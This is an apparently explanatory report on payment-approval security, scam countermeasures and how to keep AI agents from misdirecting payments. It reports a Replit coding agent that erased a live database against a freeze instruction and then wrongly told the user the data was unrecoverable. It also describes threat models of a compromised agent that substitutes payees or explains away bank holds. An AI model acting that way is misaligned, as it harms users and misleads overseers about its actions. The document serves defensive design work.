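The Uber contractor knew they weren't logging in, which was enough information to refuse. The executives who approved a transfer at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025 didn't have enough information to do the same. Bybit was moving a large amount of ether, a digital currency, between two of its own accounts. To prevent anyone from moving the money alone, the transfer needed approval from chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives. Half an hour after Zhou approved it, his finance chief called to say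 the ether was gone. Hackers backed by North Korea had stolen $1.5 billion, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report based partly on an interview with Zhou.

The hackers had tampered with the outside software that Bybit used for approvals, so that it displayed the intended transfer while the executives authorised a different one. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft, traced the tampering to the computer of a developer at the software's supplier. Blockworks quotes Zhou as saying that all the signers saw the correct address on their screens. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* also describes a screen showing what looked like a legitimate transfer to the intended destination.

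Bybit's rule protected it against one dishonest or careless executive. But all three approvers relied on the same false display, and a fourth or fifth would have been no more likely to notice. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped either, because the screen showed the details of the transfer they meant to approve.

*Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes an analyst who says the signers approved the transfer without checking its full details on a separate hardware device. That check could have exposed the mismatch if the device had shown the details in a form they could understand. But the signers were approving a routine transfer and had no reason to suspect the main screen, and people are least likely to make an optional second check under those conditions.

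## Approvals tied to the exact action

At Bybit, three executives saw one transfer on their screens and authorised another. Engineers can prevent this mismatch by having software outside the agent's control prepare both the order and the details shown on screen, and by making the approval valid only for that order. The agent can still choose a bad payment and argue for it, but it can't show the approver one payment and carry out another.

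### The timber payment, step by step

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of university lecture slides, describes this design for agents in general. The person approves one exact action, never a goal such as paying the week's invoices. For the building firm's £4,800 payment, it could work like this:

1. The agent proposes the payment to separate software, perhaps run by the bank. The agent itself has no password or key that could move money.
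2. The software writes the order as a fixed record, with the payee's name and account number, the amount, the invoice number, an expiry time and a random number for one use only. If a field is missing or the firm's rules forbid the payment, it stops here.
3. The owner's phone builds the screen from that record. If the agent's explanation appears at all, it sits in a separate box with a label.
4. If the owner approves, the phone calculates a digest of the record and signs it with a secret key that the agent can't reach.
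5. Just before paying, the software recalculates the digest from the order it is about to send and checks it against the signature. It also checks that the facts behind the decision still hold, for example that the invoice is still unpaid.
6. The software sends that order and records the result.

A digest is a short fingerprint of the data. Changing one digit of the account number produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second order with the same digest. People can't tell what an order says from its digest, so the phone has to calculate the digest from the record it shows on the screen. If the phone received only the digest, the owner would be signing an order they couldn't see.

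| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| After the approval, someone replaces the account number or adds a zero to the amount | The digest no longer matches, and the software refuses to pay |
| Someone submits the same approval twice | The software has already used up the random number, and refuses |
| The approval arrives late | It has expired (the slides allow 15 minutes) |
| The firm pays the invoice some other way in the meantime | The last check fails, and the software refuses |
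| Before the approval, the agent puts a criminal's account number in the order | The phone shows the criminal's number, and if the owner signs, the money goes there |

As the last row shows, the design makes a hidden substitution visible, but the owner still has to notice it. The design also protects only what is in the record. If the record contained the payee's name but not the account number, someone could change the number without affecting the digest.

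The software's record of the result matters because the agent's own report may be false. The slides cite a coding agent from the company Replit, which erased a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to freeze changes. Nobody had seen the exact command before it ran, and the agent then wrongly told the user that the data couldn't be restored.

Exact matching also blocks harmless changes. If the supplier corrects the invoice to £4,790 after the owner approves it, the owner has to approve it again. This is a small nuisance for an invoice but a larger one for flights or materials whose prices change by the minute. Each repeat also adds to the prompts that people stop reading.

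### Dynamic linking in payment law

European payment rules already require part of this design. Article 5 in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of an EU regulation, applies to payments that need strong customer authentication. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and create an authentication code specific to both. It may accept the code only for that amount and payee, and any change to either must invalidate the code. The bank must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen against forgery and alteration from start to finish. The FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* contains the same rule for the UK.

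The screen's protection matters most when an agent is involved. Suppose the agent describes the timber payment in a chat window and the owner then approves it in the bank's app. Only the app's screen has this protection, so the owner should rely on the details shown there rather than the chat.

Article 5 doesn't specify whether the screen has to show the payee's name, the account number or both. It also doesn't cover the purpose of the payment. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but the rule doesn't mention how the total is split. If the owner approves £4,800 for the timber supplier and £1,200 for an electrician as one batch, a bank could arguably comply with a code that stayed valid if someone swapped the two amounts. An agent that pays a week's invoices will often produce batches, and a careful bank would cover each amount separately.

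### What current systems show and hide

Three newer specifications apply the same idea to online checkouts, shopping agents and cryptocurrency.

| System | What the person sees before signing | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The payee's name or web address, the total, and the card or account | What the payment is for |
| Agent Payments Protocol, person present | The final checkout and its payment | The options the agent rejected, and why |
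| Agent Payments Protocol, person absent | Limits on what the agent may buy | The actual purchase |
| Readable signing | A plain description with the amount and recipient | Further instructions inside the transaction |

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft web standard, moves the final payment dialog from the shop's website to the browser. The customer's device verifies the customer, for example by fingerprint, and signs the details shown on the screen together with a one-time challenge from the bank. The website can start the dialog but can't skip it or change the details after they are signed.

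The shop still supplies those details. W3C describes a shop that tells the bank it is charging $100 but has the browser show the customer $1. The signature then covers $1, so the bank can catch the mismatch, but only if it compares the signed amount with the charge. In ordinary online payments, the bank has to trust that the shop showed the right amount, and the customer may not notice a wrong charge until they read their statement.

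The browser is a trusted display only if the agent doesn't control it. An agent that only works on web pages has no more control over the browser than the shop's website does, but one that can change the browser's own settings or code has more. For a browser agent, a dialog on a separate phone would therefore be safer. The feature will also probably exist only in Chromium browsers, such as Chrome, for the foreseeable future, according to Chromium's *Intent to Ship*.

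### Mandates for shopping agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed for purchases in which the agent may be the attacker. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the shop first signs the final checkout. The agent then assembles two documents called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, each containing a digest of the signed checkout. A "trusted surface" shows them to the user for signing. This surface must run on ordinary, predictable code, not a language model. The shop checks that the digest matches the checkout it offered, and the payment provider checks the payment mandate. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) can carry these mandates and requires the purchase mandate to include the shop's signature as well, so both sides have committed to the same terms.

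When the user is absent, the agent signs the final purchase, and the shop and the payment provider check it against limits the user signed earlier. Suppose the user allows the agent to buy up to £5,000 of timber before Friday. A compromised agent couldn't spend more than that, but it could buy £4,900 of timber that the user's firm doesn't need, and every signature would be valid. Tighter limits reduce that risk but also block more purchases the user would have wanted.

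AP2 also allows weaker arrangements. One organisation may fill several roles, so the company that supplies the agent could also run the trusted surface. Even when the user is present, a shop may accept a mandate without a signature from the user's own key because the mandate comes from a listed agent provider. The shop then relies on that provider for evidence that the user approved.

### Readable signing for cryptocurrency

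Cryptocurrency users often have a different problem. Their device shows the true transaction, but in a form they can't read. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced a shared system for readable descriptions on the Ethereum blockchain. It uses a format set out in *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), which is still a draft. Each description is a template such as "Send {value} to {to}". The wallet, the app or device that holds the user's keys, fills in the amount and recipient from the transaction itself.

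The values therefore come from the transaction, but someone else writes the words around them, usually the developer of the app the user is dealing with. A false template could make a harmful transaction look harmless. Castillo and colleagues require the wallet to check that a template belongs to the program the transaction will run. Bruikman adds independent reviewers who vouch for templates, and each wallet decides whom to trust. *Onchain Clear Signing*, a proposal from the offline signing device maker Kampela, would keep the descriptions on the blockchain to avoid relying on third parties.

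Some transactions contain instructions for a second program. If the wallet has no template for those instructions, it may show only a digest, which doesn't let the user see what they are approving. The wallet may also replace a long address with a name, which misleads the user if the source of the name is wrong. Castillo and colleagues recommend showing the full address too.

Showing users a transaction's predicted effect on their balance doesn't fully replace a description of the transaction. Ledger, which makes signing devices and started work on the format, points out that a legitimate transfer to another blockchain can look like a total loss. Users who see only the prediction could wrongly refuse the transfer.

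### Do people compare the details?

An accurate screen stops a compromised agent only if the person notices that something on it is wrong. In the 2008 paper *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues had participants make payments at a simulated bank. The bank texted them the account number and a code to copy, and the researchers sometimes altered the number. According to Electronic Payments International's *SMS password secrity*, 21% of the altered payments went through when five or more digits were wrong, and 61% did when only one was. The 21% figure is probably closer to ordinary bank fraud, because a criminal needs an account they control and can rarely choose one that differs by a single digit.

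People did better in a small preliminary test in *IntegriScreen* (2020), correcting 51 of 56 simulated changes to payment details (91%) with no training in what to look for. But they were typing in the details themselves, so they had the correct values at hand and were often looking at the right field. The building firm's owner types nothing and may never have seen the supplier's account number. The screen could show the number from the last payment next to the new one, with a note that they differ, so that the owner has something to compare.

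In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 cryptocurrency users and found that 78% said they check the amount and 71% the recipient. Checking those two fields isn't always enough. In a separate test with 30 people, 43% would sign a request for permission to spend a limited sum, and 40% would sign one with no limit.

The main experiment compared an ordinary wallet screen with one that added a plain description and coloured risk labels. All participants saw the same six simulated requests.

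| Request | Signed, ordinary screen | Signed, description and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap currency | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Permit unlimited spending | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | 32.7% | 17.7% |

The clearer screen cut approvals of both high-risk requests. The average approval rate for the other four rose from about 65% to 74%, so the screen did more than make everyone cautious. This is better than in most of the earlier experiments, where stopping more bad requests usually meant rejecting more good ones. The exception was the request to move or swap currency, which the screen labelled as medium risk. Nearly half of the people who saw that label refused, and some participants complained that the screen gave no reason for a medium rating.

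Many participants said they relied on the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do with an accurate description alone. In the experiment with four approval screens, people who saw only the exact details still approved many unsafe requests. A label is also only as accurate as the software that assigns it. Qin and Duan report 128 participants, but their percentages and statistical tests fit a group of about 103, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact figures.

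Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested approval screens in *Approve What, Exactly?*, using 15 language models as approvers and no human participants. A screen built from the action raised the share of bad requests caught from 30% to 98%, but the models also refused 16% of harmless near misses.

### When the true action is the wrong one

None of these systems can check whether the owner has a good reason to pay. If the agent falsely claims that the timber has arrived, the phone still shows the right payee and amount, the owner signs, the digest matches and the software sends the payment. The same would happen with a fictitious investment fund, and malicious payees of that kind now account for most authorised push payment (APP) losses in the UK.

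A signature could leave a deceived owner worse off. AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to serve as evidence in disputes, which protects an honest shop from a customer who falsely denies a purchase. But if the agent lied to the owner, the same evidence proves that the owner approved that exact payment, without recording what the agent told them beforehand. Keeping the agent's explanation with the signed order would help an investigator, though it wouldn't stop the payment.

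Mr and Mrs B would have signed every transfer they made for the fake trading platform with its details shown accurately on screen, and Santander would have had a valid signature each time.

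## What delays, second people and refusals achieve in practice

A valid signature can't stop a payment that a deceived person wants to make. Banks, police and lawmakers have therefore tried measures that depend less on the payer's judgment at the moment of approval. Some give the payer information from outside the scam, and others add a delay, a second person or a power to refuse the payment. Countries usually introduced each measure for everyone at once, and sometimes introduced two in the same month, so it is hard to tell how much each one achieved.

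### Payee-name checks

In 2020, on the orders of the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), the UK's six largest banking groups introduced payee-name checks. When a customer adds a new payee or changes a payee's details, the customer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name matches the account. The receiving bank can reply that the name matches, closely matches or does not match, or that no check is possible. The customer can still pay whatever the reply.

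The check reduced honest mistakes. PSR's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) reports that the share of payments sent to the wrong account because of mistyped or mistaken details began to fall when the first banks introduced the check. It fell further as more banks joined and levelled off at the end of 2020.

The result for scams is less clear. The four types of redirection scam that the check should hinder kept rising through 2020, even relative to the growing number of payments. The PSR believes they would have risen more without it. The best evidence for this is that in the last quarter of 2020, fewer scam payments from the six groups reached firms that offered the check and more reached firms that didn't. The check apparently hindered criminals, but some of them moved to accounts it didn't cover. The PSR ordered around 400 more firms to offer it in *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage*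 (2022). The check now covers more than 99% of Faster Payments, according to the PSR's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*.

The PSR also found that a "significant number" of victims had paid after a no-match result, and some had paid after a match. Criminals explained a no-match by telling victims that a new "safe" account couldn't produce a match yet, or they got a match by using an accomplice's account and giving the victim the accomplice's name. Like the fraud totals, this evidence leaves out people whom the warning stopped.

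Paying despite a name mismatch is often reasonable. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists innocent causes, such as typing errors, joint accounts and payees who don't use their official name. At Lloyds Bank, 15% of checks gave no match, according to the blog Frank on Fraud. UK banks now run over two million checks a day, which at that rate would produce about 300,000 mismatches. UK Finance counted about 1,400 fraudulent payments a day in 2025. Even if all of them had triggered a mismatch, about 199 in 200 mismatches would have been on genuine payments. Only 24% of people in a Lloyds survey said they would recognise a mismatch as a possible sign of a scam, according to LBC's *Some people ‘ignoring crucial name-check warnings when making bank transfers’*.

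Estimates of the effect on fraud vary widely and are hard to trust. Frank on Fraud reports that Lloyds customers who received a name check had push payment fraud rates 31% lower than those who didn't. But criminals choose where the money goes, which determines whether the customer gets a check, so the gap partly reflects criminals avoiding the check. Crowdfund Insider's *Millions of UK Consumers Now at Risk of Fraud* (2022) reports that Lloyds also found transfers to firms without the check were up to 100 times more likely to lead to a fraud report. Lloyds acknowledged that the check wasn't the only cause, because large banks probably invest more in other defenses too. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee*, which promotes a technology company's case for the checks, reports 81% less fraud in the Netherlands but gives no method.

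Banks in the euro area have had to offer the payee check at no extra cost since 9 October 2025, according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). *Verification of Payee*, from Luxembourg's bankers' association ABBL, reports that the first results there were 60% matches, 19% close matches, 14% mismatches and 7% with no check possible. It is too early to see an effect on fraud in annual figures. French transfer fraud rose by €130 million in 2025, according to the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) from OSMP, France's payment security observatory, but the check was available for less than three months of that year.

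### Holding a payment

Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The hold gives the bank time to investigate and the customer time to reconsider. No published figure shows how often customers reconsider. The consultancy Frontier Economics evaluated the UK's refund rules but not the law on delays. The refund rules began in the same month, so any effect of the delays is mixed into its results.

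Singapore has holds on large, rapid withdrawals. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports that scam losses there fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, and cases involving S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5%. The holds could produce that pattern, but so could the police's other measures, such as orders to Apple, Google and Meta to fight impersonation scams.

The clearest measured result for a delay comes from French cheques. *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel* (Beau and Lasalle, 2026) reports that holds on doubtful cheque deposits stopped €158 million of fraud in 2025. Banks stopped 41% of attempted cheque fraud by value that year, up from 25% in 2020. But the person paying in a stolen or forged cheque is usually the criminal or an accomplice, and the bank can use the time to examine the cheque. The delay works without anyone changing their mind, so the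 result is only weak evidence about how delays affect deceived payers.

A delay should help most against scams that depend on hurry. Oliver, who was on his way to a meeting when he paid a fake tax official, might have reconsidered by the evening. But Mrs B was still trying to pay a week after Santander described her scam to her. For someone like her, three more days would probably change little unless somebody used the time to check the story.

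How often people reconsider largely determines whether holds are worth their cost. Suppose holding a £4,800 payment costs the building firm £10 in inconvenience. If half of deceived owners changed their minds during the hold, holds would pay for themselves as long as at least one held payment in 240 was fraudulent. If only one in 20 changed their minds, at least one held payment in 24 would have to be fraudulent. A bank could therefore hold payments on fairly weak suspicion in the first case, but would need much better detection in the second.

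### Bringing in another person

Under the UK's Banking Protocol, staff at bank, building society and Post Office branches learn to spot customers who may be the target of a scam, and call the police while the customer is still there. UK Finance reports that in 2025 the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests, and prevented £58.8 million in losses. The average loss prevented was about £4,900 per call, close to the size of the timber payment.

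In one case from April 2025, two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work and came back to their bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed the customers and were waiting outside in a van, where the police arrested them. A banking app would have shown a payment to a real company for a real service, but the branch employee could ask questions and call someone who could act on the answers.

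The £58.8 million can only be an estimate, because nobody knows which customers would have gone ahead or which of them paid the same criminal later. The published totals also exclude calls about genuine payments, which take up police time and may embarrass customers. Still, this is among the better evidence for involving a second person, because at least some of the cases ended in arrests. The main limitation is that so few people make payments in a branch.

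Banks try something similar by phone. In interviews with Frontier Economics, they described specialist teams that try to "break the spell" by talking to customers about high-risk payments. This can fail if the criminal has coached the customer, as with Mrs B.

A trusted contact is a relative or friend, named by the customer in advance, whom the bank can call if it suspects a scam. Victims' accounts give some reason to expect this to help. A relative ended Katie's scam, though the man who sent money with the reference "Alice" kept paying after his daughter stepped in. Two cases are too few to estimate how often a contact would succeed. The customer also gives up some privacy, and the arrangement could backfire if the contact is the person exploiting them.

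Many firms require one employee to prepare a payment and another to approve it. This makes it harder for one dishonest employee to steal, but its effect on scams is difficult to measure because firms rarely publish how many payments the second approver refuses. Business and other non-personal accounts in the UK lost £76 million to APP fraud in 2025, but that total doesn't separate firms with two-person approval from the rest. Two-person approval should work best when the second person has their own source of information. If an email in the chief executive's name asks for an urgent transfer, the approver is more likely to expose the fraud by asking the chief executive in person than by rereading the email.

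### Refusing against the customer's wishes

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act is meant for people who won't believe any warning. The Act, in force since 1 July 2025 according to SingaporeLegalAdvice, lets the police order banks to restrict a person's accounts. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) explains that they may do this to protect someone who is likely to send money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow on a scammer's behalf. The police consider whether the person has already paid and is still in contact with the scammer.

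An order blocks transfers, cash machines and credit, including transactions at a bank counter. It lasts 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of about six months. The person can apply to the police to withdraw money for living expenses.

Singapore's police had issued only 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in effect, two had run for the maximum period, and the police had lifted one because they judged that the person was no longer at risk. Ten of the 12 people had asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police had approved their requests.

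An order very probably stops most payments from the restricted accounts while it lasts, which no warning can do. It is much less certain whether an order changes the person's mind. Two orders reached the six-month limit, which suggests that some people may still be at risk after that time, though two cases are very few. There were only 12 orders in seven and a half months, so the law can't explain much of the fall in Singapore's scam losses unless the threat of an order persuaded other victims to stop.

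The main objection to the law is that adults are entitled to make bad decisions with their own money. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that an officer may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because nobody wants to fall into the river. He thought that when the danger is uncertain, we should warn people and then let them choose. Singapore's law applies to people who have already heard the warning and rejected it. The police could also be wrong, for instance about an unusual investment or a partner whom the family dislikes. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) was largely sympathetic to the proposed measures but still called them "intrusive".

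The government replied that existing safeguards couldn't protect people who made the transfers themselves, as victims did in 86% of cases. According to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*, the minister who presented the law described an order as a last resort and gave the example of a 64-year-old woman who had lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover. The government's argument is persuasive when the evidence of a scam is strong, because the woman didn't want to enrich a criminal, just as Mill's walker didn't want to fall into the river. It gets weaker as the police become less certain. The small number of orders suggests the police have used the power sparingly so far.

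The government had a weaker answer on milder restrictions. Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked about transaction limits or letting automatic bill payments continue, so that victims wouldn't have to apply for each withdrawal. The minister, K Shanmugam, replied that banks would need to make significant changes to their systems and that the government would not prioritise this. He added that the police handle requests for legitimate expenses quickly. Not prioritising the changes may be a fair use of resources for 12 people, but a law that covered many more would need milder restrictions.

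### Making banks refund victims

Having to refund fraud victims could give banks a reason to stop more fraudulent payments. Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to refund eligible consumers, very small businesses and charities that lose money to APP fraud through Faster Payments, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who didn't take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves. Payments abroad, to cryptocurrency exchanges or between a person's own accounts are generally excluded, so transfers like those of Mr and Mrs B would probably not qualify.

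In the first 18 months, banks returned £316 million to victims, or 88% of the losses that fell under the rules, according to PSR (2026). They rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) also counted losses outside the rules and found that refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%. Refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because the firms recorded claims differently.

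#### Did banks become more careful?

Frontier Economics thinks the new incentives contributed to the £73 million fall in annual fraud, a drop of about 21%. The pattern across firms fits that explanation. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23% and some didn't improve at all.

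Interviews support this. One firm that hadn't belonged to the earlier voluntary refund scheme said the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It added detection software, holds on risky payments, clearer name-check messages and more warnings, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Firms that already refunded most victims generally said the rules had only sped up existing plans.

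The evidence doesn't prove that the refund rules caused the improvement, because they applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Firms with unusually high fraud in 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway, as extreme figures tend to move back towards the average. The law on delays and an expansion of name checks also took effect in October 2024. But the refund rules probably contributed, judging by the reasons the firms gave for investing.

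UK Finance accepts that the rules have helped victims but argues that refunds aren't stopping the fraud. The stolen money still reaches criminals, and 66% of authorised push payment (APP) fraud begins online, on platforms that don't have to refund victims. Both views can be right, because a bank that has to refund victims has a reason to block fraud but can't remove the fake advert that started it.

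The costs of the extra protection offset most of its benefit. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spent £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. Some criminals may have moved to payments the rules don't cover, since losses on international transfers rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Counting all of that rise against the policy, and adding £18 million for scams that victims hadn't yet reported, gives a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still considers a gain likely, because it expects fraud would otherwise have grown.

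These figures leave out the inconvenience to customers whose genuine payments were delayed or refused. Frontier Economics found more friction in some cases, mainly for payments that banks considered risky, but couldn't put a price on it.

#### Did customers become less careful?

People who expect a refund might take more risks, but the PSR sees no sign of this. It points to the low share of claims that banks reject for lack of care, which fell to 2% in early 2026. But that share mostly measures how banks handle claims. Banks told Frontier Economics that the standard of care is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of claims, and others never used it.

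Better evidence is that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, and people can't rely on a refund they have never heard of. That could change if awareness grows, but being scammed is distressing even with a refund, so most people would still have good reason to avoid it. False claims are another possible problem. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the fraud, though a few banks suspect more cases than they can prove.

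### Applying these measures to an agent's request

All of these measures have a possible equivalent for the £4,800 timber payment, but only some have undergone any test with agents.

| Measure | Equivalent for the timber payment | Tests with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Name check | Software asks the receiving bank who owns the account, and shows the answer separately from the agent's text | No known test of this check; screens built from records helped people refuse more bad requests |
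| Hold | The first payment to a new account waits a day | No known test |
| Second person | The bookkeeper calls the supplier on an old number before approving | No known test with a second person; several with a second model |
| Refusal | Software blocks large payments to new accounts, even if the owner has approved them | Tests of automatic blocking on coding and office tasks, without an owner who insisted |
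| Liability | The agent's provider refunds part of the loss | No known test |

Second models and automatic blocks did well in those tests. But they compared an action with the user's instructions or with fixed rules, so they could not have checked whether the timber had arrived.

Regulators are also at an early stage with payments by AI agents. Banque de France (2026) describes these payments as still in development and expects them to comply with strong authentication rules. OSMP plans to study the security of purchases through agents in its work for 2026 and 2027.

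Blocking a payment may be easier to justify when an agent makes it than when a person does. Singapore's orders cut people off from their own money, but software that stops an agent from paying a new account leaves the owner free to make the payment through the bank. This makes the autonomy objection much weaker, although the owner loses some convenience. But a deceived owner could still make the payment by hand, as Mrs B would have done, so the block works better against a compromised agent than against a persuasive one.

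For a hold to work when an agent is paying, the bank should tell the owner directly why it is holding the payment. Otherwise, an owner who sees that the payment is stuck will probably ask the agent, and the agent can explain the delay away, as Ruth's caller explained away her bank's warning.
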